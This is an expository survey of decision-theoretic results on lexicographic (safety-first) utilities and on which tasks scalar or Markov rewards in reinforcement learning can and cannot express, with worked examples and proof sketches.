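The length depends on how many levels of importance the preference has. McCarthy and colleagues define these levels by comparing pairs of improvements. Moving from y to x is infinitely more important than moving from t to s if even a tiny chance of the first outweighs an almost certain chance of the second. Two improvements belong to the same level if neither is infinitely more important than the other. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) had already used classes of this kind to explain Hausner's hierarchy. McCarthy and colleagues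 prove that the levels can form any ordered pattern, including an infinite sequence or a pattern with no most important level.

Shakerinava and colleagues restate Hausner's theorem with a vector of finite length d and no limit on the number of outcomes. This is too strong in general. Suppose each outcome is the number of ticks a clock makes before it stops. An agent prefers the lottery with the lower probability of no ticks, breaks ties by the lower probability of exactly one tick, then of exactly two, and so on. This preference is complete, transitive and satisfies independence, but no finite vector represents it because it has infinitely many levels, one for each number of ticks.

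The utility vector can be finite even when there are infinitely many outcomes. Nakamura gives the example of a person who ranks gambles by their average payout and breaks ties in favour of the lower variance. The payout x can be any amount in an interval, yet the two-entry utility (x, −x²) represents these preferences, because among gambles with the same average, a lower variance means a lower average of x².

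Nakamura also gives a fourth axiom. Given the other three, it holds exactly when n entries are enough. It rules out any chain of n + 1 improvements in which each is infinitely less important than the one before. For n = 1, it is equivalent to continuity, given the other three axioms.

### The Safety First axiom

Nakamura's axiom is hard to check against intuitions about real choices. Shakerinava and colleagues propose a simpler condition that leads to exactly two entries. They single out one unsafe outcome, written o†, and call their axiom *Safety First*. For all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and every ε greater than 0,

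εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

Any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, even if p is the best safe lottery and q is the worst. (Here ε is an ordinary positive number, not an infinitesimal.)

Their proof that this violates continuity generalises the three-outcome example. Let p and q be safe lotteries with p better than q, so that o† ranks below both. Continuity requires some α for which αp + (1 − α)o† is exactly as good as q. No such α exists, because the mixture contains some risk and is worse than q whenever α is less than 1, and it equals p, which is better than q, when α = 1.

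Shakerinava and colleagues then assume completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, but continuity only for safe ones. They also require at least two safe outcomes that are not equally good, since otherwise there would be nothing for a second entry to represent.

Safety First covers only comparisons in which one lottery is entirely safe, but independence extends it to the rest. Suppose one lottery yields o† with probability 0.1 and p otherwise, while another yields o† with probability 0.2 and q otherwise. Independence lets us remove the 0.1 chance of o† that they share, which leaves p against a lottery that yields o† with probability 1/9 and q otherwise. Safety First implies that p is better. If both lotteries had the same chance of o†, removing it would leave p against q. The lottery with the lower risk is therefore always better, and the safe outcomes matter only when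 the risks are equal.

The resulting utility is

u(o) = (0, u′(o)) if o is safe, and (−1, 0) if o is unsafe,

where u′ is an ordinary utility function for the safe outcomes. A lottery that is safe with probability α has the utility (α − 1, αv), where v is the expected value of u′ given that the outcome is safe. For example, take a lottery with a 1/3 chance of o†, a 1/2 chance of x and a 1/6 chance of y, and let u′ be 8 for x and 4 for y. Given safety, the expected value is 7, and the utility of the lottery is (−1/3, 14/3).

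Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety, which leaves out the factor α. This does not change how lotteries are ranked, because the second entry matters only when both lotteries have the same α. But without the factor, the utility of a mixture would not always be the average of the utilities of its parts. The proof establishes the two entries directly, so it does not need the finite-length version of Hausner's theorem.

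Economists had used a similar utility long before. Blume and colleagues describe how Chipman modelled an investor who wants above all to avoid ruin. Ruin has the utility (0, −1), and the positive levels of wealth have (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on. If we subtract 1 from every first entry and then subtract the new first entry from the second, ruin becomes (−1, 0) and the other outcomes become (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on. Hausner's theorem permits both steps, so this is the utility that Shakerinava and colleagues derive. Chipman used the same method for people who care most about reaching a target level of wealth, to explain why someone might both gamble and buy insurance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a two-layer lexicographic utility for the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that lets people switch it off.

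### Rewards for sequences of events

An agent in an MDP experiences a sequence of events, not a single outcome. To obtain a reward for each event, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called *Memorylessness*. Putting an event e in front of every possible continuation must either leave the ranking of the continuations unchanged or make them all equally good. In the second case, e is terminal, and nothing that follows it matters.

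If e is not terminal, the continuations have the same ranking with e in front as without it. The two sets of utilities must then be related by one of the transformations that Hausner's theorem permits. For a continuation τ, this gives

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e·τ is the sequence that starts with e and continues with τ, r(e) is a vector reward, and Γ(e) is a matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. For terminal events, Γ(e) is zero. With a single entry, the formula reduces to the usual discounted reward, and Γ(e) is an ordinary discount factor that may depend on the event.

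Here too, the theorem gives a finite vector for an infinite set of sequences, but Memorylessness does not guarantee one. The clock preference satisfies this axiom because an extra tick at the start adds one to every count and preserves the ranking. If there are finitely many kinds of event, limiting the length of sequences would make the vector finite.

*Temporal γ-Indifference*, a stronger axiom adapted from Bowling and colleagues, replaces the matrix with a fixed discount rate γ. It requires that putting the same event before two continuations multiply the difference in their utilities by γ. Every utility is then a discounted sum of the vectors r(e), so if there are finitely many kinds of event, the utility vector has finitely many entries.

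When Safety First holds, the matrix for an event that is neither terminal nor unsafe has the rows (1, 0) and (r(e), γ(e)), where r(e) is now the scalar reward for the second objective. The formula becomes

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the continuation is safe. Every unsafe sequence has utility (−1, 0), whatever rewards came before the disaster. An early reward therefore counts only in runs that stay safe, so it is multiplied by this probability. Suppose an event has reward 2 and discount factor 0.9, and the continuation has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe and a second entry of 5. The second entry for the whole sequence is (1 − 0.1) × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.3. Discounting each entry separately would give 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, which counts the early reward even in runs that end in disaster.

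The 1 in the top row means that the first entry is not discounted, so a disaster after a thousand steps is as bad as one now. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove a theorem about optimal policies in lexicographic MDPs, but it does not directly cover this case because it requires a discount factor below 1 for every entry.

The paper acknowledges that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only if the objectives cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. It proposes no new algorithms and describes lexicographic optimisation as still challenging. Its theorems concern rewards that must work in any environment, so a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a particular task if the environment is known and fixed.

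### Two different impossibilities

Debreu's theorem rules out every real-valued function, but only for an uncountable set of options. The three-outcome argument works for a countable set of gambles, but it rules out only expected utilities. Suppose the options are the good outcome, the plain outcome, and gambles on the good outcome with a catastrophe probability of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Scores of 2 for the good outcome, 1 for the plain one and −1/n for the gamble with risk 1/n rank all of them correctly. No expected utility gives this ranking. If the utilities are scaled to 1 for the good outcome, 0 for the plain one and −M for catastrophe, any gamble with a risk below 1/(1 + M) has a higher expected utility than the plain outcome, and the list contains such a gamble for every M.

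If the probabilities can take any value, no real-valued utility function can represent lexicographic preferences over lotteries on three outcomes, even if a lottery's utility doesn't have to be an expected value. This is because the lotteries provide the continuum that Debreu's proof needs.

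## What scalar and Markov rewards can and cannot express

Strict priority violates the continuity axiom, so no scalar reward can fully express it. Scalar rewards also fail on some tasks unrelated to priority. Recording more of the past in the state is enough to fix some of these failures, but for other tasks no scalar reward works, however much the state records. We can see where lexicographic priority belongs by identifying which assumption each task violates.

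### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- A *set of acceptable policies* divides policies into good and bad ones.
- An *ordering of policies* can also distinguish great policies from good ones, and may leave some pairs unranked.
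- An *ordering of trajectories* ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. It can express a task such as reaching the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

The environment has finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount rate. Policies are deterministic, so they always take the same action in a given state. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if exactly those policies have the highest expected return from the start state. A looser criterion lets the acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. For the two kinds of ordering, the returns must follow the order Alice gave.

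Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

### A counterexample with two rooms

Suppose an agent starts in a left-hand room with two buttons. Pressing either button moves it to a right-hand room with the same two buttons, and pressing either one there moves it back, so it alternates between the rooms forever. Policy 12 presses button 1 in the left room and button 2 in the right room, and the other policies are named the same way. Alice wants the agent to use a different button in each room, so 12 and 21 are acceptable, while 11 and 22 are not.

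Let l₁ and l₂ be the rewards for the two buttons on the left, and r₁ and r₂ the rewards on the right. The policy that presses i on the left and j on the right has the return

V(ij) = (lᵢ + γrⱼ) / (1 − γ²).

The sums V(12) + V(21) and V(11) + V(22) are equal because each contains each of the four rewards once. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. So no Markov reward expresses the task at any discount rate, even by the looser criterion.

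If 11 is also acceptable and only 22 is not, a reward can satisfy the looser criterion but not the stricter one. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2 gives returns of 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0 for 11, 12, 21 and 22, so all three acceptable policies beat 22. But any reward that gives those three policies equal returns gives 22 the same return.

A more natural task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is any policy that goes north in some cells and east in others. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. A Markov reward can therefore make any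 single deterministic policy the only optimal one, by giving a reward of 0 for its actions and −1 for all others, but it cannot do the same for the policy "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability".

Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies have the same return under every reward, so no reward can make only one of them acceptable.

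A scalar reward can express lexicographic priority in this setting because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight on the first objective ranks them all correctly.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that decides whether a Markov reward for a given task exists, and finds one if it does.

1. For each policy, compute ρ(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted.
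2. The return of the policy is the sum of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. This is linear in the unknown rewards R, so each demand that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to find the rewards that make the winning margin ε as large as possible. If the best margin is positive, these rewards express the task. If it is not, no Markov reward does.

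In the two-room example, the inequalities include V(12) ≥ V(11) + ε and V(21) ≥ V(22) + ε. Because V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22), adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε. The largest possible margin ε is therefore zero and, by the procedure's test, no reward exists.

For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure checks only the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. Checking the fringe is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever making it worse. Starting from an acceptable policy, these changes cannot lead out of the set, because they would have to pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse than the acceptable ones. So the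 optimal policy is in the set. Starting from an unacceptable policy, the changes must therefore enter the set through the fringe, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy and is also worse than the acceptable ones.

The running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's description. The description can be very long, because an environment with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic policies to order. The efficiency also depends on allowing any real number as a reward. If rewards must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists for an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

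A designer can look for one reward that works in several environments by combining the inequalities it must satisfy in each, but a task may be expressible in each environment separately and not in all of them together. Suppose there are two states, and in one environment action 1 keeps the agent where it is while action 2 moves it to the other state. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Doing so takes the agent to the first state and keeps it there in one environment, but does the same with the second state in the other. A reward that depends only on the state would therefore have to favour each state over the other, which is impossible.

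The procedure is hard to use in practice because the designer must know the transition probabilities exactly and be able to list the acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues raise a related objection to defining goals by behaviour, arguing that the agent has little left to work out if the goal already specifies the policy.

### How often rewards fail

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings and ran the procedure on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount rate of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks were expressible by the looser criterion than by the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became less alike, which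 fits the two-room example, where the two acceptable policies differ in both states. Inexpressible tasks therefore occur outside contrived examples, but people do not choose tasks at random, so the experiment does not measure how often a Markov reward fails on tasks that they care about.

A second experiment tested a reward that the procedure had designed, using a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. Under the two acceptable policies, the agent was extremely cautious. Next to the fire, it chose a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error, soon found one of these policies under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies. This is a fair test of the procedure, but it favours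 the designed reward, which Abel and colleagues computed from the policies that the agent was supposed to find.

### When a scalar Markov reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries of histories, defined without reference to the environment. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every step from some point on, the lottery over its histories up to that step is at least as good as the other policy's.

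If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a scalar reward always exists, provided that it may depend on the whole history. After each step t, pay the agent the change in utility,

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h is the history so far. The payments in a run then add up to the utility of the whole run. But whoever pays the agent has to remember everything that has happened.

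A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. In the original version by Bowling and colleagues, the discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. They state the axiom entirely in terms of lotteries. If A and B are any two lotteries of histories and γ stands for γ(t), the agent must be indifferent between

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise, and
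- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

When γ is 1, the agent is indifferent between two fair coin flips, one between t·A and B and the other between A and t·B, where t·A is A with the extra step t in front. In general, putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), as in the version for vectors. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of the single step t, then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the formula for a discounted Markov reward. The converse also holds, so the five axioms hold exactly when some scalar Markov reward, with a discount factor for each step, represents the preferences.

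This theorem builds on two earlier papers. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a fixed discount rate cannot capture every preference we might consider rational, and gave axioms that justify a discount rate that depends on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, simplified the axioms. In their scalar setting, Memorylessness gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. A stronger axiom, Additivity, fixes every multiplier at 1, so the rewards are simply summed. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom is equivalent to Additivity when γ is always 1, and to Memorylessness when γ may also exceed 1.

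Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way. Abel and Ho informally summarise the 2021 theorem as stating that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This is too strong, because if there is only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

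### What goes wrong in the two rooms

Bowling and colleagues use their framework to explain both counterexamples. Policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories, so choosing between them has no effect in that environment. Preferring one of them breaks the assumption that policies matter only for the histories they produce.

The two-room task violates the fifth axiom. In the right room, button 2 is better than button 1 if the agent pressed button 1 in the left room, but worse if it pressed button 2 there. An earlier step can shrink the difference in utility between two continuations but cannot reverse it, because γ(t) is never negative.

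The task becomes expressible if the state also records the last button pressed. If the reward is 1 for pressing a different button from last time and 0 otherwise, policies 12 and 21 receive 1 at every step after the first, while 11 and 22 always receive 0. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Abel and others that describes a procedure for adding this kind of information to the state.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) keeps the original states and uses a vector reward with a lower bound on each expected return. In the two-room task, button 2 earns (1, −1), button 1 earns (0, 0), and the bounds are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of button 2 presses must lie between 2 and 8. With γ at 0.9, this number is 0 for policy 11, 4.74 for 12, 5.26 for 21 and 10 for 22, so only the acceptable policies, 12 and 21, meet both bounds.

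Miura proves that such bounds can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same expected visits ρ. The ρ of each deterministic policy is a corner of the set of all possible ρ, and one bound can exclude any corner while keeping the others, so at most one bound per unacceptable policy is needed. But the guarantee covers only the listed policies. An agent that presses buttons at random also has a discounted count of 5 for button 2, so it passes the test although it often presses the same button in both rooms.

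The bounds are essential, because the task is still inexpressible if we compare the vectors lexicographically instead. The equation V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22) holds for each entry of the vectors, and the sum of two lexicographic improvements is also an improvement, so we reach the same contradiction as before.

### Aversion to risk

Risk-averse people prefer a guaranteed, fairly good result to a gamble with a somewhat higher average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function f to the amount received, so that each additional unit adds less value. Skalse and Abate ask whether a designer who has a Markov reward with return G can find another Markov reward whose return is f(G).

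They prove that this is impossible unless f only rescales G and adds a constant. More precisely, if the discount rate is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions the same way, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out the standard risk-averse functions, including the exponential, the logarithm and the quadratic.

The proof considers sequences made of only two transitions, a and b. If γ is 0.5, a sequence of a's and b's works like a number written in binary, so the sequences produce every possible division of the total discounted weight between a and b. Larger values of γ also allow every division. The returns under both rewards are linear in this division. Because every division is possible, the sequences that tie under one reward determine the other reward up to its zero and unit.

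The right choice can depend on the past, which a Markov reward cannot take into account unless the state records it. Skalse and Abate mention a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. Suppose the agent maximises the expected square root of its total reward, without discounting. If it has nothing so far, it should take the certain 5, which is worth √5 ≈ 2.24, because the gamble is worth ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66. If it already has 100, it should take the gamble, which gives ½ × (√111 + √100) ≈ 10.27, because the certain 5 gives √105 ≈ 10.25.

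If the state records the running total of rewards, the designer can set each step's new reward to √(new total) − √(old total), and these new rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a similar record of past rewards, called a *stock*, to the state, which lets it handle goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

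Skalse and Abate's theorem covers all sequences, including many that cannot occur in a particular environment. They acknowledge that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can apply any function to the return because the state determines the past. They consider this exception of little use because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might fail in another one.

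### What an agent could do

Skalse and Abate also introduce *modal* tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning.

They formalise such a task as a reward R(s, a, τ) that depends on the transition probabilities τ as well as on the state and action. In any one environment τ is fixed, so an ordinary reward can express the same task. But no single ordinary reward can express it in every environment, unless the dependence on τ makes no difference to the ranking of policies. The proof is only a few lines long. The practical importance of the result depends on how much the designer knows about the environment. A designer with a map can list the states from which there is a way back, but a designer without one would first have to explore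 the environment, which is normally the agent's job.

Instructions about possibilities can be safer than instructions about outcomes. An agent trained in an imperfect simulation may underestimate how dangerous some state is. Telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one gives it a margin for error.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn such tasks but have not implemented it. While learning the main task, the agent also learns how well it could return to the start from each state. The reward for the main task depends on this estimate and falls to zero in states from which the agent cannot return. The reward is still one number per step, but it changes as the agent learns more about the environment.

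### Three kinds of failure

If the state records the whole history, the designer can choose any utility function over histories and deliver it as rewards step by step. The expected return is then an expected utility, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a scalar reward can represent any preference over lotteries of histories that satisfies all four axioms. It cannot represent a preference that violates independence or continuity, whatever the state records, because ranking lotteries by expected utility always satisfies both.

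| Task | What it violates | Does it help to record the history? |
|---|---|---|
| Press a different button in each room | The condition on time | Yes |
| Maximise the expected square root of the total reward | The condition on time | Yes |
| Maximise the average minus a penalty on variance | Independence | Not for the full ranking |
| Maximise one return while keeping another within a limit | Independence and continuity | No |
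| Lexicographic priority | Continuity | No |

Modal tasks do not fit into this table, because the missing information concerns the environment and not the past.

The first two tasks satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and violate only the fifth. Adding the missing history to the state repairs them, but a larger state can make learning slower. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards which depend on the whole history may not be a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. These two tasks only require storing one button or one running total, which is much easier.

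In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others within fixed limits. Bowling and colleagues point out that such problems violate both independence and continuity. For example, suppose a delivery robot may cause an expected damage of at most 1. Driving fast gives 10 deliveries and a damage of 2, driving carefully gives 5 deliveries and a damage of 1, and staying in the depot gives 0 of both. Careful driving is better than fast driving, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot stays in the depot half the time, whichever way it drives. Fast driving then gives an average of 5 deliveries and a damage of 1, which is allowed, while careful driving gives only 2.5 deliveries. The preference has reversed, which violates independence because both options were mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion.

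Continuity fails when careful driving has an expected damage of exactly 1, the limit. Careful driving is better than staying in the depot, which is better than driving fast, so continuity requires some mixture of careful and fast driving to be exactly as good as staying in the depot. No such mixture exists, because any chance of driving fast raises the expected damage above 1 and makes the mixture worse than staying in the depot.

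A more detailed state does not help the robot because the limit applies to an average over all possible runs. Whether fast driving is acceptable in one run depends on how likely the robot was to stay in the depot, and that probability is not part of the run's history.

A penalty on variance is harder to classify. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding to the state. Once the state records the first reward, some scalar reward makes this policy optimal. But the penalty's ranking of all policies also violates independence. Suppose the score is the average total minus four times its variance. A certain 0 scores 0 and ranks above a fair coin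 toss between 0 and 1, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. If we mix each of them half and half with a certain 1, the first becomes a fair coin toss and scores −0.5, while the second yields 1 with probability 0.75 and scores 0.75 − 4 × 0.1875 = 0. No scalar reward can produce this reversal, even if the state records the full history.

A lexicographic preference over expected returns violates continuity but satisfies independence, so it keeps some useful properties that constrained problems lose. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite lexicographic MDP with every objective discounted, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. One can be found by choosing, in each state, an action whose vector of optimal action values is lexicographically highest. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts and may have to randomise. If the delivery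 robot could only drive fast or stay in the depot, it would do best to toss a coin to decide between them. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence and conclude that the basic properties of optimal policies do not require continuity.

Letting the reward depend on history does not help it express lexicographic priority either. In the example of the good outcome, the plain one and the catastrophe, the agent chooses only once, so there is no history to record.

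### Is scalar reward enough?

These results settle part of the dispute over *Reward is Enough*, the 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues. *Scalar reward is not enough* quotes their claim that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as solutions for special cases, and prefer the more general approach of maximising a cumulative scalar reward.

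A scalar reward can express a weighted combination of objectives. It can also express different trade-offs over time if the discount factor may vary or the state contains enough history. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2022 paper by Pitis and others shows that adding rewards with different discount rates can make the best policy change over time. Including the time in the state solves this, because the designer can then discount each reward at its own rate before adding them.

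The claim about risk is false for the standard risk-averse functions if the reward must be Markov on the original states. But Silver and colleagues define reward as a special observation that the agent receives, and an observation can reflect the running total. Under that definition, a scalar reward can represent any utility function of the total, but not a penalty on variance.

A scalar reward cannot represent constrained or lexicographic preferences on either reading, so it cannot represent every goal. Silver and colleagues wrote only that it can represent a wide variety of goals, which is true.

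A scalar reward with enough memory can represent any measure of utility that is the expected value of some function of the returns in each run. This qualifies the reply by Vamplew and colleagues that an agent with vector rewards can optimise any measure of utility directly. For these measures, the vector is only more convenient, for instance because the designer can change the function later without measuring the objectives again. A vector can express more than a scalar only if the agent compares policies in a way that violates independence or continuity, such as comparing average returns lexicographically or holding them to fixed limits.

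The theorems do not settle whether intelligence could arise from maximising a scalar reward. An agent might become highly capable by pursuing a goal that a scalar can express, even if no scalar can express some other goals. The theorems also do not show that agents with vector rewards would be safer. Vamplew and colleagues defend that claim with qualitative arguments and evidence from biology.

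## How a large finite weight finds the right policy but not the right order

A scalar reward can express a task in a weak sense, by giving the policy the designer wants the highest expected return, or in a strong sense, by making expected returns rank every pair of policies as the designer would. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on the first objective makes the lexicographically best policy optimal, so a scalar reward can express strict priority in the weak sense. Apart from degenerate cases, no scalar reward can express strict priority in the strong sense.

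Skalse and Abate mainly use the stronger sense. They consider the weaker one trivial when the task is a single deterministic policy, since every such policy is optimal under some Markov reward. However, to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, whereas a designer who puts a heavy weight on safety does not need to.

### Why a finite weight is enough for the best policy

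Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns on the first and second objectives, with the same discount rate, and let the agent maximise the score

W × J₁ + J₂.

With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies. Among these, let g be the smallest positive difference in J₁ between any two, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest J₂. Any weight W greater than D/g is large enough, for the following reasons:

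1. If two deterministic policies differ in J₁, the better one leads by at least g, which adds at least W × g to its score. The other policy can make up at most D through J₂, and D is less than W × g. So the policy with the higher J₁ has the higher score.
2. If two deterministic policies have the same J₁, the one with the higher J₂ has the higher score. The score therefore ranks all deterministic policies lexicographically.
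3. A policy that randomises has the same expected returns as a lottery that picks a deterministic policy at the start of each run. Its score is the average of their scores, so it can be optimal only if every policy in the lottery is optimal. By steps 1 and 2, those policies all have the lexicographically best pair of returns, and so does their average.

Every policy that maximises the score is therefore lexicographically best among deterministic policies. It is also best among all policies, because Shakerinava and colleagues proved that some deterministic policy is always optimal in a finite, discounted lexicographic MDP. If we only need to find the best policy and not rank the others, g can be the gap between the highest J₁ and the second highest.

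An environment with a continuum of actions may have no smallest gap between their probabilities of harm. Suppose an agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, the probability of harm is x², and the task value is x. Strict priority for avoiding harm requires a speed of 0. The score x − Wx² is highest at x = 1/(2W) for any W above ½, so an agent that maximizes it always moves. With W = 100 it chooses a speed of 0.005, and with larger weights the speed gets closer to 0 but never reaches it.

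### The three policies again

Policies A, B and C have the vectors (−0.010, 1), (−0.010, 5) and (−0.011, 100), and strict priority ranks them B, A, C. B scores higher than C when 0.001 × W exceeds 95, so the weight W must be above 95,000. A scores higher than C only when W is above 99,000, which equals D/g.

| Weight on avoiding harm | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
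| 90,000 | −899 | −895 | −890 | C, B, A |
| 97,000 | −969 | −965 | −967 | B, C, A |
| 100,000 | −999 | −995 | −1,000 | B, A, C |

A weight of 97,000 puts the right policy first but gets the order wrong. A weight of 100,000 orders the three policies correctly but still misranks some random mixtures of them. Suppose the agent follows C with probability e and B otherwise. The mixture's probability of harm is 0.010 + 0.001e, so strict priority ranks it below A for every positive e. At a weight of 100,000, the mixture scores −995 − 5e and A scores −999, so the mixture ranks above A whenever e is below 0.8.

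To rank this mixture below A, the weight has to be greater than

95,000 + 4,000/e.

The weight must exceed 495,000 for e = 0.01 and about four billion for e = 0.000001. The required weight grows without bound as e approaches zero, so at any finite weight some of these mixtures rank above A. B still has the highest score at any weight above 95,000, because the mixtures always score less than B.

### Why no other scalar reward does better

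Skalse and Abate prove that using a scalar reward other than a weighted sum cannot avoid the problem. Their Theorem 1 applies to any ranking of policies that depends only on the expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ for k objectives. If some scalar Markov reward reproduces such a ranking in a given environment, then so does a weighted sum of the k original rewards. The theorem covers rewards that apply a curved penalty at each step, and gated rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

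The proof works because the return under any Markov reward is linear in the discounted visits ρ(s, a). Policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ tie in the ranking, so they must have the same scalar return. The scalar return is therefore constant along every direction in which all the Jᵢ are constant. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the Jᵢ, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

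This last step requires that one can vary the visits slightly in every relevant direction and still have the visits of some policy. It works if we start from a policy that gives every action a positive probability. (Skalse and Abate rely on a lemma that the set of possible visits is open, which is false because the set includes its boundary. The proof needs only an interior point.)

The theorem resembles a result on group decisions that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group in which each member maximises expected utility, as does the group as a whole. He showed that if the group is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each member the same expected utility, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many trajectories,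 and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries, so Skalse and Abate needed a new proof.

Their Corollary 2 implies that no scalar Markov reward reproduces the lexicographic order if at least two of the objectives are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. An objective is trivial if every policy has the same expected return on it. Two objectives are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same way, and opposite if they rank them in reverse. If no two objectives meet this condition, policies that tie on the first non-trivial objective also tie on all the others, so its reward alone gives the whole order.

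The corollary follows from Theorem 1 and the calculation above, applied to A, B and C. A scalar reward that gave the right order would have to score policies by w₁J₁ + w₂J₂. The weight w₂ cannot be zero, because A and B would tie, or negative, because A would beat B. If w₂ is positive, dividing by it gives the score WJ₁ + J₂ with the finite weight W = w₁/w₂, and this score ranks some mixture of B and C incorrectly.

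Skalse and Abate use a different proof. A scalar reward that represents the lexicographic order cannot reverse the ranking by J₁. According to a 2022 theorem by Skalse and others, two non-trivial rewards that never reverse each other's rankings must be equivalent. The scalar reward would therefore be equivalent to the first objective, so it would leave ties that the second objective should break.

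### How large the weight has to be

A designer who needs only the best policy still has to choose W. Operations researchers have studied this problem in *linear programs*, which optimise a linear function under linear constraints. In *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) call it well known that a weighted sum can have exactly the same optimal solutions as a lexicographic linear program. With k objectives, the weights are Nᵏ⁻¹, …, N, 1 for some large N. They trace the usual way of choosing such weights to a 1983 paper by Sherali and Soyster.

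Those earlier weights depend on the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. Sugishita and Carvalho give a value of N that works for all right-hand sides. After scaling all coefficients to whole numbers, N must be at least

3 × Δ × c,

where Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of constraint coefficients, and c is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective.

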